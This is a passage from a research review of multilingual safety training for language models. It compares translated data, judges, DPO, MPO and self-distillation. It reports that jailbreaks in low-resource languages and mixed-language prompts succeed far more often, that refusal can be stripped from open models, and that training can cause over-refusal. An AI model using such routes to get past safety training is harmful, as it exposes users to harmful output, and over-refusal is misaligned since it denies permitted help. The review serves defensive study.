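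Translation worked much better in *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025), which translated an English safety dataset into Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Thai and Chinese and used it to train a guard model. A guard trained only on English data had an average F1 of 64.2 across several benchmarks, while one built on the same base model with simple machine translations averaged 81.7. On MultiJail's human-translated Thai prompts, the share of harmful prompts caught rose from 46% to 87%.

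These findings conflict less than they seem to. Joshi and colleagues started from ordinary English instead of Singlish slang, and used Google's translator, which did not refuse harmful text. Their English guard had no data in the other languages, so even mediocre translations could add a lot, whereas LionGuard 2 already had good local text. Also, none of the eight languages in Joshi and colleagues' study is low-resource by Deng and colleagues' thresholds. The study is good evidence for machine-translated safety data in Thai, but provides little evidence about Yoruba.

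A developer might not need data in every language. Joshi and colleagues trained versions of the guard on different numbers of languages and tested each on 17. On prompts from their own test set, the average F1 rose from 79.1 with two training languages to 84.3 with four, but only to 85.3 with twelve. If this held for low-resource languages, a developer could skip the least reliable translations, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does, because the 17 were languages such as Dutch, Korean and Danish.

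A guard model also has an easier task than an assistant. It only has to label text as harmful or not, so a softened insult can still be a useful training example if it remains an insult. An assistant also learns how to word its answers from the responses in its training data. If all the Tamil refusals it trains on are stiff translations, it may learn to refuse in unnatural Tamil.

### Harms that English data does not contain

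A safety dataset translated from English contains only the harms that somebody recorded in English. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a case documented by Inuwa-Dutse (2025) in which a model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people. An English dataset is very unlikely to include a question about those products, so even a perfect translation would probably miss this harm.

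Joshi and colleagues tried to make English data more relevant to each target culture before translating it. One model picked out the examples tied to a particular culture. Another, chosen partly because it did not refuse to handle harmful text, rewrote them in English for each target culture, changing details such as names, foods and festivals. In the version for India, a request for a joke about Jewish people became a request for one about Sikhs. Four models then voted on whether the new text was harmful, and the researchers kept it only if the majority agreed with the original label.

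This rule protects against bad rewriting, but it also discards many of the examples in which culture matters most. If a remark is harmless in the original setting but a serious insult in the new one, its label changes and the rule discards it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed list of harms, applied to English text, may miss harms specific to one culture.

The rewriting raised the average F1 by 1.1 points over plain translation. On the culturally specific part of the test set, F1 rose from 93.0 to 94.8. The same procedure produced that test set, so it contains only harms the procedure can generate, and a guard could score 95 on it and still miss the Hausa case.

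Lemofouet and colleagues write that native speakers validated this dataset, but Joshi and colleagues describe their method as fully synthetic, with no human input needed. GPT-4o rated the rewritten examples 3.74 out of 5 on average, and people reviewed a small subset. The researchers noticed that the rewriting model sometimes returned a text unchanged or made only superficial edits. A native speaker could probably have caught many of these cases quickly, and could also have suggested missing harms.

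### How one mistranslated prompt reverses a ranking

Translation errors become more serious when a model also ranks the responses. Suppose a model translates the English preference pair described earlier into Bengali. It translates both responses, [refusal with a reason] and [what was requested], accurately, but it picks the wrong verb in the prompt. [harmful request] becomes [harmless question], much as in MultiJail's mistranslated question about stealing a car.

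If translation into Bengali turns a harmful prompt into an ordinary question, copying the English label would train over-refusal, but having an LLM judge rank the Bengali responses afresh can be worse. The refusal now looks absurd because it lectures someone who asked an ordinary question. The other response doesn't really answer the question either, but it is on roughly the right subject, offers clear steps and sounds cooperative. A judge that reads Bengali well would notice what the steps are for, but a weaker one may prefer them, and the instructions requested in the original prompt then enter the training data as the chosen response.

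One such pair among thousands would hardly matter. The effect of many depends on how often the judge is right about pairs of the same kind. Let *q* be the probability that it picks the better response, and let *m* be the margin inside σ in the DPO loss, counted as positive when the model being trained favours the better response. If that model can't tell the correctly labelled pairs from the others, its expected loss is

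$$-q \log \sigma(m) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-m)$$

This is smallest when σ(m) = q, which means that training pushes the margin towards

$$m = \log \frac{q}{1-q}$$

| Judge is right | 98% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin the model learns | 3.9 | 1.1 | 0 | −1.1 |

Random errors in a judge's labels weaken the training signal without reversing it, and a judge that only guesses provides no signal. Consistent errors are more dangerous. If a judge reliably rates fluent compliance above a clumsily translated refusal, it can be right less than half the time on those pairs, and the model trained on its labels learns to comply with harmful requests.

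Translating the prompt back into English would expose the error in this example, because the question would come back harmless. Joshi and colleagues built a filter that uses back-translation. A classifier labels the original English prompt and the back-translated one, and the filter discards the example if the labels differ. This is a sensible design for low-resource languages because the classifier only needs to work in English. But it can't catch an insult that has become milder and is still labelled harmful, or an error that the second translation happens to undo.

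### What agreement between judges and people shows

Studies of multilingual jailbreaks often report that their LLM judge agrees closely with people, as Deng and colleagues did in their pilot. This agreement is reasonable support for using a judge to count refusals, but much weaker support for using one to rank training data.

Some of the reported agreement between AI and human judges is weaker evidence than it sounds because it compares only totals. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 300 replies in MultiJail's ten languages. People labelled 136 replies unsafe and GPT-4o labelled 150, which the paper reports as a discrepancy of 4.6%. With those totals, they could have disagreed on as few as 14 replies or, if they labelled entirely different replies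 unsafe, as many as 286.

For the low-resource languages, the annotators read Google's English translations of the replies. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that safety is still straightforward to judge this way, and they are probably right about spotting refusals. But a translation can tidy up a garbled sentence or weaken a threat, and then the annotators can't notice what GPT-4o missed in the original. The researchers also compared GPT-4o with Claude Haiku 4.5 on one model's replies and found similar totals, but two models can make the same mistakes in Javanese.

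In a study by Al Sahili and colleagues, a judge from a different model family rated 99.6% of the translations it assessed as preserving the intended meaning. The researchers treat this result as automatic quality control, not as proof that the translations are faithful.

Even perfectly measured agreement depends on which replies are in the sample. Suppose that 90 of 100 pairs contrast a clear refusal with a clear answer, and the judge ranks 98% of them correctly. The other 10 contrast two fluent answers, and the judge can only guess, so its overall accuracy is about 93%. The judge is therefore useful only on the easy pairs, where it is least needed. If the developer then uses it on data in which half the pairs are difficult, its accuracy falls to 74%.

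A judge that knows very little Swahili can often recognise a refusal by its stock phrases. Two fluent answers to a question about self-harm are harder to rank, because they may differ only in whether one mentions a dangerous detail or in whether its tone is kind or contemptuous. To rank them, the judge has to understand nearly every sentence and know how a Swahili speaker would take it.

There is some direct evidence that LLM judges are less reliable outside English. One example is the human relabelling of XSafety answers, though it left out Bengali. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* also found that the reliability of an LLM judge, compared with human review, varied by language. It reports on a joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with over 6,000 prompts in ten languages. Both results concern judging whether a single reply is safe, which is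 usually easier than choosing between two acceptable replies.

There is less evidence on reward models, and it is less encouraging. The reward model in *The Language Barrier* did no better than chance in low-resource languages, and by the formula above, a DPO model would learn essentially nothing from such a judge. That reward model was built on Llama 2. A current model would very likely do better, but a developer should measure its accuracy in the target language before relying on it.

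LionGuard 2 offers a practical way to check which AI models can be trusted to label safety data. Tan and colleagues had six people and six language models label the same examples, then used a statistical test to find which models best matched the people. They chose three of the models to label the whole dataset. The examples were Singaporean texts, mostly in English or Singlish, so the result doesn't carry over to Tamil. The same method can still be used for Tamil with only a modest number of human labels, provided that the examples include difficult ones.

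### Filtering for translation quality

Another common safeguard is to generate more data than needed and have a model discard the worst of it. Lemofouet and colleagues cite the Hindi project as finding that 40,000 filtered samples matched or beat 200,000 unfiltered ones, but the project's own results are more mixed. Those results also come from supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, not from preference data.

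Paul and colleagues had a model score each translation from 1 to 5 for fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format, and kept only those with full marks. A further check scored how well each translated response fitted its prompt. The two checks removed about half the data. They then fine-tuned a Hindi model on English data plus different amounts of Hindi, and ran four tests covering open-ended questions, maths, following instructions and conversation.

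With Llama's translations, a model trained on 40,000 filtered samples scored higher than one trained on 200,000 unfiltered samples on three of the four tests, but with Google's translations it did so on only one. When Paul and colleagues filtered both the fine-tuning data and the preference data and then ran DPO, the model trained on filtered data scored lower on three of the four tests with either translator, usually by a small margin. Filtering therefore saved a lot of training with little loss in scores, but it didn't reliably produce a better model.

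An earlier project, *Adapting Multilingual LLMs to Low-Resource Languages using Continued Pre-training and Synthetic Corpus* (2024), found no improvement from adding translated Hindi data to fine-tuning, but adding 60,000 translated and filtered Hindi samples to the DPO stage did improve the model overall. Translated preference data can evidently help in Hindi, at least for general ability.

None of the four tests measured safety, and a filter that suits general instructions could damage safety data. The further check scored responses partly on helpfulness, defined in its instructions as how useful and actionable a response is. Because a refusal isn't actionable, a judge that applied this definition literally would delete good refusals and keep harmful answers. A developer should therefore separately inspect what such a filter does to the unsafe 5%.

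Joshi and colleagues designed their filter to keep translations with small changes in meaning as long as the safety label still applies. It discards only translations that a model judge scores below 3.5 out of 5. Adding the filter raised the guard's average F1 from 83.1 to 84.2, a small gain in the ability the data was supposed to teach.

### Filtering refusals from a stronger model

Filtering had a much larger effect when it removed unsuitable responses instead of poor translations. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". The teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, replied to about 28,000 XSafety prompts in ten languages. The researchers fine-tuned three small open models on the unfiltered replies and tested them on MultiJail. They later repeated the training with only the replies that another model had classified as simple refusals.

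| Unsafe answers | Before training | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The unfiltered replies raised Gemma's rate of unsafe replies by 16.6 percentage points, with increases of 14 points in high-resource languages and 18 in low-resource ones. The 16.6-point figure is often repeated, but Gemma is the smallest of the three models. Qwen's increase was small but consistent over repeated runs, and Llama's was not statistically significant.

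Zhang, Liu and colleagues treated every reply from o1-mini as a safe refusal. But many XSafety prompts aren't plainly harmful, and o1-mini often gave a careful, partly helpful answer. The classifying model labelled 33% of the replies as these "boundary" answers and 57% as simple refusals. A student model trained on these replies may learn to answer sensitive questions without learning the judgement that made o1-mini's answers acceptable.

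The results for simple refusals support this explanation. The filtered dataset was smaller, so Gemma's safety may have declined less partly because it had less training, but that can't explain why Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start. The researchers also suggest that distillation magnified o1-mini's own flaws and made the student models forget earlier safety training. The evidence for forgetting is that all three models lost 4 to 9 points on a maths test, with or without the filter. The researchers did not directly test whether o1-mini's flaws were magnified.

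Another danger is that training can make a model somewhat better at answering in a language without teaching it to refuse harmful requests in that language. This happened with Qwen in Swahili, which was not in the training data. Before training, 87% of its Swahili replies were invalid. After training, that share fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of unsafe replies rose by a similar amount.

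Simple refusals are the safest data for a model to write in a low-resource language, because they are short, formulaic and easy to check. But a dataset of only refusals may teach a model to refuse harmless prompts too. MultiJail can't show whether the filtered students had begun to do this, because it contains only harmful prompts. The filter had also removed many of the examples of sensitive questions that deserve an answer. To restore the good ones, a developer needs a judge that can tell a careful answer from a harmful one in that language. For now, in languages such as Yoruba, that probably means paying a fluent speaker.

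## Whether multilingual adversarial training closes the gap

Multilingual adversarial training means training a model on harmful prompts in several languages so that it learns to refuse them. Krasnodębska and colleagues used a more conventional form of it, generating thousands of preference pairs in each language. *MPO* and *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* use another form, with the model's own behaviour in English as a guide. A developer who can't pay fluent speakers in every language could use this second approach.

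| | Training data | Training languages | Test languages absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MPO* | 100 English preference pairs and their translations | English and six others | None alone, four within mixed prompts |
| *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* | Harmful prompts in parallel translation, without responses | Four | Six |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | 2,889 preference pairs per language | One to twelve | Up to eleven |

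Each method lowered the average rate of harmful answers, but the gap closes only if the rate in low-resource languages falls to the English rate. The average can fall because a model improves in Korean and Arabic while its rate in Swahili stays the same.

### Copying the strength of English refusals

DPO trains a model to prefer the refusal in each pair, without regard to how strongly it already prefers refusals in English. MPO (multilingual reward gap optimisation) measures the strength of the English preference and trains the model to match it in other languages. The measure is the reward gap:

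$$RG = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

Here *y_w* is the refusal, *y_l* is the harmful response, and |y| is the number of tokens in a response. Dividing by length matters because refusals are usually short. Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens with a log-probability of −1 each, and a harmful response has 200 tokens at −0.5 each. The refusal has the higher total log-probability (−20 versus −100), but the harmful response has the higher average per token, so the reward gap is −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5.

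On 100 harmful prompts, the gap for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 1.58 in English and 0.04 in Bengali. A typical token of the refusal was therefore about 4.9 times as probable as a typical token of the harmful response in English, but only 1.04 times in Bengali. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in English and 55% in Bengali.

MPO then minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (\beta\, RG_{\text{target}} - RG_{\text{English}})^2 + \lVert h - h_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$$

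The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the model, so it is a fixed target for each pair. In the second term, *h* is the model's internal representation of the English prompt, and the term keeps it close to the original so that English doesn't get worse. With β = 1, a Bengali pair with a gap of 0.04 and an English target of 1.58 contributes (0.04 − 1.58)² ≈ 2.37 to the first term, which falls to zero when the Bengali gap reaches 1.58. DPO has no such stopping point. (The paper's appendix says that a gap already above the target is encouraged to stay or grow, but minimising a squared difference would shrink it.)

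The researchers took 100 English prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and paired the model's own refusal to each one with the harmful response in the dataset. Google Translate put these pairs into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, for a total of 700. They trained three models on the pairs, once with MPO and once with DPO, and tested them on MultiJail. GPT-4o judged the replies, and irrelevant replies counted as successful attacks along with unsafe ones. Averaging the published rates by tier gives this picture, with the last column in percentage points:

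| Attack success rate | English | Chinese | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Low-resource minus English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, before training | 14.6% | 20.3% | 34.6% | 43.7% | 29 |
| After DPO | 6.3% | 3.2% | 9.2% | 30.0% | 24 |
| After MPO | 2.2% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 11.6% | 9 |
| Gemma 2, before training | 2.5% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 17.5% | 15 |
| After DPO | 2.2% | 7.3% | 8.6% | 18.6% | 16 |
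| After MPO | 0.6% | 4.8% | 5.4% | 12.2% | 12 |
| Qwen2.5, before training | 12.7% | 10.2% | 15.9% | 85.6% | 73 |
| After DPO | 11.4% | 10.5% | 12.9% | 84.3% | 73 |
| After MPO | 7.3% | 6.7% | 11.0% | 73.0% | 66 |

MPO did better than DPO in every tier of every model, and it cut Llama's gap by about two-thirds. DPO slightly lowered Gemma's average over the six languages but raised its rate in the low-resource ones, an increase that the average alone would hide. MPO didn't close the gap in any of the three models. Llama's low-resource rate was three times its English rate before training and five times afterwards, so its gap grew as a ratio. But the difference in percentage points matters more to a person asking in Bengali, and by that measure the improvement is large.

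The researchers blame Qwen2.5's result on its poor command of Bengali and Swahili. The model often gave replies unrelated to the prompt, and on a test of ordinary conversation it scored 2.4 out of 10 in Swahili, compared with 7.8 in English. Preference training on 100 examples per language was unlikely to fix that.

MPO passes on whatever level of safety the reference language has. Using Llama's Bengali reward gap as the target for every language raised the average attack success rate from 31.9% to 58.2% and more than doubled the English rate. For Qwen2.5, Chinese was a better reference than English. English would be a bad reference for a model whose gap is reversed, such as Grok.

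The method also depends heavily on its details. Llama's average rose to 45.1% without the division by length, and to 42.1% with a more usual penalty for drifting from the original model. The researchers explain the second result by saying that this penalty is too restrictive, but a restrictive penalty should keep the model close to its original 31.9%, not make it less safe.

They also translated the training pairs with three versions of an open translation model, the smallest with 600 million parameters. MPO beat the other methods with each version. But a prompt that becomes harmless in translation would train the model to over-refuse, because MPO copies the strength of the English refusal.

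### Training without responses

Self-distillation requires no response data in any language. A "teacher" and a "student" start as the same model but receive different prompts. For instance, the student gets a harmful request in Bengali, while the teacher also gets the English original and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training then makes the student's answers more like the teacher's, so the model learns to behave in Bengali as it would if it also had the English version.

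The comparison takes place one token at a time. At each position, teacher and student each assign a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of

$$w_t \times \text{KL}(p_{\text{student}} \,\|\, p_{\text{teacher}})$$

over the answer. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, one beginning a refusal and the other beginning a compliant answer. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is

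$$0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.9} + 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.1} \approx 1.03$$

If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, this falls to 0.04.

The weight *w_t* is larger where the teacher is confident and the student assigns a low probability to the teacher's preferred token. In the example, the student's part of the weight is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. For a routine word that the student already gives a probability of 0.95, it is 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on the tokens where the student would diverge from the teacher, such as the start of a refusal.

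The researchers trained on XSafety prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. For comparison, they trained the same models with DPO on preference pairs that GPT-4o wrote entirely in each prompt's language. The DPO results are therefore a direct test of AI-written safety data. The six MultiJail languages absent from training were Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese. GPT-4o again judged the replies, and invalid ones again counted as successful attacks.

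| Attack success rate | Four training languages | Italian, Vietnamese, Korean and Thai | Swahili and Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 13.7% | 11.8% | 57.3% |
| After DPO | 9.8% | 9.5% | 59.0% |
| After self-distillation | 2.2% | 1.7% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 9.7% | 16.1% | 54.4% |
| After DPO | 3.3% | 2.9% | 30.0% |
| After self-distillation | 1.3% | 1.5% | 4.6% |

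These figures are for the version of self-distillation in which the student writes the training answers. Having the teacher write them worked about as well.

In languages with plenty of text, it made little difference whether the language was in the training data. Even ordinary DPO transferred to Italian and Thai. A developer may therefore not need separate safety data for each of these languages.

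DPO modestly lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success rate from 22.2% to 15.6% in Bengali, which was in the training data. The rate stayed at 94.9% in Swahili, which was not in the training data. Most of the gap between the two languages existed before training, so it isn't strong evidence that DPO fails to transfer to low-resource languages. Most of the Swahili failures probably weren't harmful answers either, given how often Zhang, Liu and colleagues found Qwen3-8B's Swahili replies to be invalid.

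Self-distillation reduced the Swahili rate to 67.6%, but 61.0% of all replies were still invalid and only 6.7% were unsafe. In a published example, the original Qwen3 misread a harmful Swahili request as a question about a wedding. This was a failure of comprehension, although the paper describes the model's reasoning as unsafe. After self-distillation, the model recognized the harm in its English reasoning but then produced a garbled answer in Swahili.

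Javanese is a better test of transfer for Qwen3, because the model can write it to some extent. In Javanese, DPO raised Qwen3's rate from 19.7% to 23.2% but lowered Llama 3's from 39.4% to 6.7%. How far safety training carries over evidently depends on the model as well as the language.

Self-distillation came closest to closing the gap in Llama 3. The average rate across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese fell from 41.0% to 3.8%, compared with 0.6% in English after training. The Swahili rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1%, although the model had received no Swahili data. According to the paper, invalid replies were negligible for this model. That may be an underestimate, because Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that only 12.5% of replies from a Llama 3 model of the same size were unsafe on the same prompts, while the combined rate for unsafe and invalid replies here is 21.2%. Even if some of the gain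 came from clearer Swahili, this is good evidence that safety training can improve safety in a low-resource language it didn't include.

There is also some internal evidence that the training transfers to other languages. The researchers measured the divergence between teacher and student before and after training. In Llama 3, it fell by 34% in the training languages and 30% in the others, and the student became more like the teacher in almost every language.

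Self-distillation beat ordinary DPO under every judge, but the exact order of the best methods depended on the judge. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 reassessed the replies to a second set of translated harmful prompts. For Qwen3, with GPT-4o as judge, the version of self-distillation in the table had an average rate of 7.6% and MPO had 9.1%. With GPT-5.5, the rates were 4.2% and 5.3%. For Llama 3, GPT-5.5 ranked a noise-resistant variant of DPO ahead of this version of self-distillation, by 1.4% to 1.7%.

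These experiments also test MPO independently, with less favourable results. On MultiJail, MPO reduced Llama 3's average only to 11.8%, compared with 8.4% for DPO, and it raised the rate in Bengali from 14.0% to 22.2%. However, the experiments used different training data and a different Llama version from *MPO*, and researchers presenting their own method have less reason to get the best results from a competing one. On the second set of prompts, MPO did better than DPO for Llama 3, with a rate of 4.4% compared with 8.6%. It is therefore uncertain how reliably MPO's advantage would carry over to a new model or dataset.

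### Training in twelve European languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues built the RefusEU dataset by having models write harmful prompts directly in twelve European languages, which avoids translated wording. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the refusals, and a version of it modified not to refuse wrote the harmful responses. Two guard models filtered the resulting pairs of responses. In an audit of 1,200 samples, every preferred response was a valid refusal.

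The researchers then used DPO with several mixtures of languages to train the small and large Llama models whose refusals other developers had removed. The table shows the share of test prompts that drew a harmful answer. The "lower-resource" languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which all have far more text than Javanese or Yoruba.

| Harmful answers | Before training | All twelve languages | Six high-resource languages | English only | All except English |
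|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, high-resource | 59.8% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 billion, lower-resource | 59.0% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| 70 billion, high-resource | 67.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 70 billion, lower-resource | 68.7% | 0.8% | 5.2% | 9.1% | 2.9% |

The 70-billion-parameter model trained on all twelve languages had a gap of only about half a percentage point between the two groups, small enough to call the gap closed on this test and in these languages. But when trained only in English, the larger model gave harmful answers in the lower-resource languages almost three times as often as the smaller one.

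For the smaller model, the twelve-language mixture was the worst of the four on average, although the paper's text describes it as the best for both model sizes. The mixtures also range from 2,889 pairs in English to 34,668 pairs in all twelve languages. The additional data may have helped the larger model, but it can't explain why the smaller model did better with less data.

Part of the explanation may be that the small model often replied in English. After English-only training, the share of its answers in the correct language dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A model that switches to English can use the refusals it has just learned in English. The safest of the other open models that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, almost always replied with the same short refusal in English. That reply is safe, but a Slovak speaker might not understand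 it.

The researchers also trained the small model on one language at a time. In seven of the eleven languages other than English, training on English pairs led to fewer harmful answers than training on pairs in the language itself. For example, after training on Latvian, the model gave harmful answers 8.1% of the time in Latvian and 35% in English. After training on English, the rates were 6.2% in Latvian and 0.9% in English. These results fit better with a shared refusal mechanism that is easiest to train through the model's strongest language, and are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model mainly needs examples in the target language.

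These results probably overstate what a developer could expect elsewhere. The test prompts came from the same procedure as the training prompts, with the same categories of harm and styles of attack. The guard models that filtered the training data also judged the replies. Both Llama models had also learned to refuse before someone removed the behaviour, and restoring it may be easier than teaching it for the first time.

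### Mixed prompts that were not in the training data

*MPO* also tests its trained models on the mixed-language prompts from *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, which combine up to ten languages. Each training pair was in a single language, and four of the languages in the prompts, Italian, Vietnamese, Thai and Javanese, were absent from the training data.

| Attack success rate, mixed prompts | Before training | After DPO | After MPO |
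|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 18.1% | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 2 | 4.8% | 5.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 34.6% | 37.5% | 26.3% |

MPO clearly generalised to these unfamiliar mixtures in Llama, where successful attacks fell from 57 to 5 out of 315. Gemma improved by only nine prompts, and Qwen still failed on more than a quarter of the prompts. DPO helped Llama but left the other two models slightly worse off.

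The mixed prompts were easier for these models than prompts in one low-resource language. Before training, Llama's rate was 18.1% for mixed prompts and 43.7% for Bengali and Swahili. About a fifth of each mixed prompt was in English, which may have been enough for the model to understand it and refuse. The low rates after training may therefore be due in large part to the English words, and a prompt that mixed Bengali with Hindi could be harder.

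None of these projects trained on code-switched preference pairs, so they can't show whether such pairs would help beyond training in separate languages. The ten-language prompts are also artificial, so developers whose users code-switch or transliterate need to test their models on that kind of writing.

### Which languages lose usefulness

Safety training can also damage a model's general abilities, sometimes far more in low-resource languages than in English. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* measured this with MMMLU, a translated multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Its Llama 3 results include Yoruba, which was in neither the safety training nor the safety tests.

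| Correct answers | English | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.5% | 38.5% | 36.4% | 30.6% |
| After DPO | 61.6% | 30.7% | 17.4% | 13.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning on refusals and other safe responses | 28.3% | 25.4% | 13.7% | 2.9% |

DPO lowered Llama 3's score by less than one point in English but by 19 points in Swahili and almost 18 in Yoruba. A developer who checked only the English score would have missed nearly all of the damage. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers to many questions, either by refusing or by failing to choose an option. It may still have had the knowledge, but the result is much the same for a Yoruba speaker who can't get a usable answer.

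Such losses aren't inevitable. Qwen3's average score rose slightly after the same DPO training, and self-distillation left Llama 3's scores almost unchanged, including in Swahili and Yoruba. In *MPO*, DPO with only 700 pairs lowered Llama 3.1's scores by less than one point on average. Training on less safety data may do less harm, although the two studies also used different data and learning rates.

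Some apparent gains are suspicious, too. Qwen3's score on English maths problems rose from 52% to 84% after self-distillation. Training on harmful prompts shouldn't teach a model arithmetic, so the original model probably lost marks for problems such as incomplete answers or the wrong format. Its gains in other languages may have a similar cause.

Krasnodębska and colleagues found almost no loss on a similar exam, but they also collected answers to 50 everyday requests per language, such as rephrasing a text or writing politely to someone. A model judge rated the answers for fluency and correctness. The small model's ratings fell more in the lower-resource languages. The large model usually became more fluent but less correct, and its correctness fell most in the lower-resource languages. Translating the requests into English and the answers back worked better for the small model. Exam scores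 alone would not have shown this difference, because the exam only requires a model to choose an option, not to write.

Over-refusal is harder to detect than lost knowledge. Exams and maths problems contain few questions that look dangerous, so a model could keep its scores while refusing every question about medicines or knives in Bengali. The risk is obvious with RefusEU, where the chosen response is always a refusal, and less obvious with self-distillation, where the teacher can give a helpful answer. But the trained Llama 3 had an attack success rate of 2.0% on MultiJail, lower than its teacher's 3.8%. Imitation does not clearly explain why a student would become safer than its teacher, and one possible explanation is that it learned to refuse too readily. Testing the model in each language on harmless questions that look dangerous would show whether it did.

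Self-distillation also cost less. The researchers spent about $1,200 on having GPT-4o write preference pairs, while self-distillation needed no outside responses. A developer starting with a new language would still have to pay for accurate translations of the prompts. Self-distillation took longer to train, at 3.0 GPU-hours for one pass through Qwen3's data compared with 1.55 for DPO, but it still did better when both had only 30 minutes, with an average rate of 11.0% against 20.5%.

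### How safety training comes undone

The starting models in Krasnodębska and colleagues' experiments show how easily someone can reverse safety training in an open model. Meta's original 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 3.0% of their test prompts on average, compared with 67.9% for the version with the refusal direction removed. The rate rose in all twelve languages, including those for which Meta had done no safety tuning. A shared refusal mechanism makes safety easier both to train in many languages and to remove from them.

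A developer can also reduce a model's safety by accident, as happened when training on harmless Portuguese data made a small Gemma 3 model less safe. The rates reported for MPO and self-distillation were measured right after safety training, so a company that later adapts one of those models for customer service in Swahili can't assume the rate will stay the same.

Self-distillation can even make a model more vulnerable to jailbreaks than it was before training. The researchers normally keep the teacher frozen, but when they updated it gradually along with the student, the results depended on the update rate. At the fastest rate they tried, Qwen3's average attack success rate on MultiJail rose from 21.7% before training to 35.5%. Presumably, the teacher picked up the student's mistakes and the student was then trained on them.

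A separate guard model avoids some of these problems. Developers can fine-tune the assistant without changing the guard, and retrain the guard without damaging the assistant's Swahili. But a guard doesn't make the assistant any less willing to comply with harmful prompts that get past it, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the guard. Developers should therefore test the assistant both alone and with the guard, in each language, after every round of fine-tuning.
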